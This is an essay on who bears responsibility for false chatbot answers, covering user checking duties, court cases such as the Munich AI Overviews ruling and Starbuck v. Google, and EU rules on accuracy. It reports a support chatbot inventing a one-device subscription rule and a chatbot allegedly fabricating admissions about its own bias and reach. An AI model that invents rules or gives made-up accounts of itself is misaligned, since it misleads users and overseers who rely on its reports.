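How much checking a source needs depends partly on what kind of source it is. Philosophers have long disagreed about why we may believe what other people tell us. David Hume thought we may because experience has shown us that people usually tell the truth. Thomas Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe each other, and that a listener may believe a speaker without first having such evidence, until there is a reason for doubt.

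Reid's view doesn't apply well to a language model, which has no natural tendency to tell the truth. That leaves Hume's method of keeping track of how often the source has been right. But the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to do this, and users seldom get any.

The philosopher Richard Moran emphasises that telling someone something also means giving them your word. A doctor who tells a patient that a drug is safe takes responsibility for the claim, and the patient can blame the doctor if it is false. A chatbot can generate the same sentence, but nobody can fine it or take away its licence. Šekrst (2026) likewise argues in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that a system without genuine understanding remains a tool for processing data.

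Developers share the duty with users even if a chatbot is called an instrument. If a thermometer reads two degrees low, a nurse should notice that the patient is plainly feverish, but the manufacturer is still responsible for the fault. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot answers in fluent sentences. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) argues that people tend to attribute meaning and intent to such language and so take it for the truth. Developers chose that format, so they share responsibility for the trust it creates.

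### When checking is too much to ask

Users would lose much of the benefit of asking a language model if they had to check everything it said. A regional court in Munich made this point in a May 2026 judgment on Google's AI Overviews, which had linked two publishing companies to scams (LG München I, 2026). Google argued that users could compare an answer with its links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link themselves.

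That objection is strong for simple facts, because checking when a museum opened means doing the search that the answer was supposed to save. It is weaker for research. Finding a relevant court case may take an hour, while confirming that a suggested case exists takes a minute, so a lawyer who checks still saves time.

Lay people often can't judge a specialist answer. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that it can be rational to rely on experts whose reasons we can't assess, and nobody expects patients to repeat a drug trial. Lay people can still check whether a drug named in the answer exists and ask a pharmacist about it. Some have no pharmacist, doctor or lawyer to ask, and we can't reasonably blame them for not making a check they couldn't make, but they can avoid presenting the answer to others as established.

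Links that don't support an answer make checking harder. In the Munich case, the Overview's first source was a law firm's warning about a different company, and it didn't mention the publishers. A reader would have had to read all of it to be sure of that, and would then have known only that the claim was unsupported. The developer largely determines how much work checking takes, but a reader who can't find support for an accusation can choose not to repeat it without spending any more time.

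AI summaries often appear unasked, which weakens the premise that users choose to rely on them. In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" when someone typed a publisher's name, and the Overview then began its answer with "Yes". A person who had suspected nothing could hold a false belief after two clicks. People have little control over what they believe after reading something, but they can still decide whether to act on it or pass it on.

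The hardest objection to answer is that warnings shift blame away from the companies that profit. In January 2026 Google told a federal judge in Illinois that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that in June, after the Munich ruling, a spokesperson said Google invests heavily so that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information". Both statements could be sincere, but a company that encourages people to rely on a product can hardly argue that no sensible person would rely on it. Wachter and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2023, when Microsoft advertised Bing's chatbot as a "research assistant" but elsewhere told users to double-check its facts.

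A warning doesn't shift blame from the developer to the user, because there isn't a fixed amount of blame to share. If a cook serves a bad oyster and a waiter who has smelled it carries it to the table, the waiter's fault doesn't excuse the cook. Likewise, a user who ignored a warning may have been careless, but that doesn't mean the developer took enough care. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that US courts should hold the companies liable for the harm.

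Relying on users to check answers also fails to protect the people and companies that false answers are about. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the government had never sued it. A customer could have called the attorney general's office, but it was easier to hire another installer. The error harmed Wolf River, which had no way to make customers check.

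### A duty that grows with the stakes

A duty to check everything is too strict, and no duty at all is too lax. One way to find a middle position is to compare the expected benefit of a check with its cost. Checking is worthwhile if

p × d × n × h > c,

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, n is the number of people who would rely on the answer, h is the average harm to each if it is wrong, and c is the cost of checking. The US judge Learned Hand proposed a similar rule for negligence in 1947.

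Suppose an answer has a 9% chance of being wrong, a one-minute search would catch four errors in five, and each person misled would lose five minutes (the last two figures are invented). If only one person would rely on the answer, the search would save an average of 0.09 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.36 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes. If 50 people would rely on the answer, the search would save an average of 18 minutes in total, so the person posting it should search first.

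Experts have a greater duty to check. A doctor is more likely than a lay person to notice a wrong dose and can check it faster, and more people will rely on what the doctor says. A false answer from a developer's model may reach millions of people. If 10,000 of them each spend a minute checking it, they spend about 167 hours on an error that the developer could perhaps have corrected once. But the developer doesn't know whether a user wants the answer for a quiz or a prescription, so it can't judge the potential harm as well as the user can.

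A private question usually requires little checking if only the person asking could suffer and the harm would be small. But privacy alone doesn't remove the duty to check. A parent who asks about a child's medicine in a private chat is risking someone else's health, and should check the dose against the leaflet or with a pharmacist.

A shared post needs more care because its readers can't see how the poster got the information. Adding "this is from ChatGPT and I haven't checked it" warns them that the claim is unverified, which is better than nothing but unlikely to undo a serious accusation. For breaking news, waiting a few hours is an easy check, since professional fact-checks may have appeared by then.

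A signed document requires the most checking, more than the formula implies. By signing, the author gives readers the assurance Moran describes, and they reasonably skip checks they think the author has made. Professional rules for lawyers, accountants and scientists already hold signers responsible. Checking a report's 40 references at five minutes each would take a little over three hours, a small part of the work of writing it.

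What to check depends on the kind of error. Checking whether something exists can reveal that the model invented it, but catching a misjudged context requires reading the source and asking whether it applies.

| Use | To catch an invention | To catch a misjudged context |
|---|---|---|
| Private question with something at stake | Look up the drug, law or product by name | Ask whether the answer fits the purpose, such as eating rather than cleaning |
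| Shared post | Find the event or quotation in an independent report | Open the source and check its date, its place and whether it is a joke |
| Signed document | Find every cited work | Read the cited passage and confirm that it supports the sentence |

These checks also suggest how to divide the work between developers and users. Developers are well placed to prevent invented references, because software can compare each one with an index before the user sees it. They are also responsible when a chatbot presents a satirical page as news, since their system selected the page. But only the man who ate sodium bromide knew that he wanted something to put on his food. If he didn't say so, a developer could at most have made the chatbot ask what he wanted it for.

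### How courts have divided responsibility

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website said Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The same answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said and that the correct information was elsewhere on its site.

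The tribunal found that Air Canada had been negligent. It described the airline's position as treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. (The two fares add up to $10 more than the total in the decision, so the damages were apparently $10 too low.)

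The ruling in Moffatt's case against Air Canada is too narrow to support the conclusion in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* that it made companies liable for what their AI systems tell people. The legal scholar Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, in an email included in Daly (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. The tribunal also relied on the relationship between a business and its customer, which someone defamed by a chatbot doesn't have. Air Canada never explained what kind of program it used, and Moffatt's chat took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the program may not have been a language model.

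Companies don't always dispute their responsibility. In April 2025 a support chatbot at Cursor, which makes AI coding software, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. A co-founder publicly corrected it. The next month the insurance market Lloyd's of London began offering cover for claims over such failures, according to PYMNTS.

OpenAI won the case Walters brought over the embezzlement story. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled that Walters had not shown a defamatory statement, fault by OpenAI or recoverable damages. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the test for the first was whether a reader could reasonably take the statement as "describing actual facts". The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT could hallucinate, had seen the warnings and had reason to doubt this answer. Someone who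 sees an accusation in an AI summary while looking for a phone number is in a very different position, so the ruling doesn't show that a disclaimer always protects the developer.

The activist Robby Starbuck has sued Meta and Google over false statements. The Meta case was settled in August 2025, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, so it produced no ruling on liability. The Google case is still open, and in July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss it (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

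Starbuck lists 22 statements, including that he had shot a man in the leg and taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. Google doesn't claim they are true. All 22 date from August to October 2025, after Google had merged Bard, an older chatbot, into Gemini, although Claims Journal (2026) presents the suit as being about Bard. Starbuck uses the earlier Bard errors as evidence that Google knew about the problem.

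As a public figure, Starbuck must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. Part of the evidence comes from Google's chatbot, which allegedly admitted that it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory. Adams called it "sensational" but allowed it because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether success is possible. Both admissions are probably invented too, since a chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other people's chats or to its makers' motives.

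The letters Starbuck sent to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements, may be better evidence. If they identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have acted, Google will find it harder to argue that nobody knew. Adams left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later, because the court didn't yet have evidence of what users had seen.

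In a third case against Google, AI Overviews allegedly stated that James Keene was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". According to his complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. The television series *Black Bird* tells how Keene went into a prison to befriend a suspected killer, so the system may have confused the two men. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene's amended complaint of 14 October alleges that the false statements continued until at least late September.

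A US law known as Section 230 usually protects websites from lawsuits over what other people post. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), by the law professor Eugene Volokh and a colleague, explains why that law does not protect AI-generated content. The Munich court reached a similar result under German and EU law, treating the Overviews as Google's own statements. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) lists the court's three main grounds: the Overviews summarised pages in new words, they added claims that none of the linked pages made, and the publishers could not have sued the owners of those pages, who had never made the accusations.

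The court compared an Overview with a newspaper headline. A publisher can be liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) cites broadly similar rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. An appeal from Hamm may bring the question before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

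The American and German rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich publishers wanted an order to stop, which under German law doesn't require proof of fault, while Walters and Starbuck had to show fault. In Munich, as in Starbuck's case, it also mattered that the company had received a complaint. The Munich publishers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and a search eight days later still produced much the same accusations. The court thought a duty to check might arise only after such a complaint, but didn't need to decide this, because Google had received one and still hadn't compared the Overview with its sources.

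Developers should at least have a duty to act on complaints, since they then know of a specific error and can check it. This isn't enough by itself, because the victim has to discover the false statement first, and a model can generate the same accusation in other words after the developer has blocked one version.

### European rules on accuracy

Individuals can also complain under data protection law. In March 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The murders were invented, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

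The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. Noyb argued that a disclaimer can't replace that duty, and asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output. A complaint under the regulation doesn't require Holmen to show that anyone believed the story. But the regulation protects only living individuals, so the Munich publishers couldn't use it, and it doesn't cover false answers about history or medicine.

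The accuracy requirements in the EU's AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or criminal justice, and not ordinary chatbots. The act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, but as Wachter and colleagues point out, people can't tell whether an answer is true just from knowing that a machine produced it.

The act's rule on AI literacy, which took effect in February 2025, required companies that supply or use AI systems to make sure their staff understood those systems well enough, but not to train the public. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with encouragement from the Commission and national governments.

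The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. Under it, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for being misinformed alone. Someone poisoned after following a chatbot's advice might have a claim, though courts will have to decide whether bad information counts as a defect in the software.

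### A developer's duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues propose a broader duty because many false answers have no identifiable victim. They call output "careless speech" if it sounds helpful and confident but contains errors, misleading references or bias. They consider small mistakes and oversimplifications, which even experts may miss, more dangerous than obvious hallucinations. Each one does little damage, but together they could degrade public knowledge over time. These are the errors users are least able to catch, so requiring users to check answers would do little about them.

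Wachter and colleagues found only limited duties in existing EU law, mainly for particular professions and public bodies. The most promising precedent was a 2013 German case about Google's autocomplete, which had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after a businessman's name. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google didn't have to filter suggestions in advance, but that once it learned of a violation, it had to act and prevent similar ones. The Munich court went further in 2026 because an Overview gives an answer, while autocomplete only suggests a question.

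The proposed duty would cover general and specialised chatbots. Developers would have to take steps to align their models with the truth, draw on a range of sources instead of whatever their training data repeats most often, and report publicly on how they do it. The public would take part in decisions about contested topics. The University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024) adds practical measures, such as building fact-checking and confidence scores into answers. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *How to ensure AI tells you the truth* describes the aim as a fundamental shift in developers' incentives.

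A duty of truth raises the worry that a regulator, or a company trying to please one, would decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues answer that no single body should do so, and that the duty concerns how developers investigate and justify claims. That helps with contested questions, but using a range of sources doesn't always bring an answer closer to the truth. For example, adding dissenting sources to an answer about whether carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change would make the answer worse. In the United States, a law imposing this duty would also face a constitutional challenge on free speech grounds.

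Enforcement would be difficult too. Wachter and colleagues concede that the harms are intangible and cumulative, which makes them hard to prove in court. Developers also could not promise that their models will never make an error, given Das and Srivastava's results. A strict duty might lead companies to make their chatbots refuse most questions. The law could instead require reasonable effort, such as testing each version, publishing its error rate and correcting reported errors.

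Developers could also do more to make models abstain. Wachter and colleagues call the neglect of truth "largely a problem of incentives", and Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about tests that reward guessing. The downside of abstaining more often can be modest. When Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy, GPT-5 avoided far more wrong answers than it lost correct ones. A regulator could measure that trade-off for each product, which would be much easier than judging whether a chatbot tells the truth in general.
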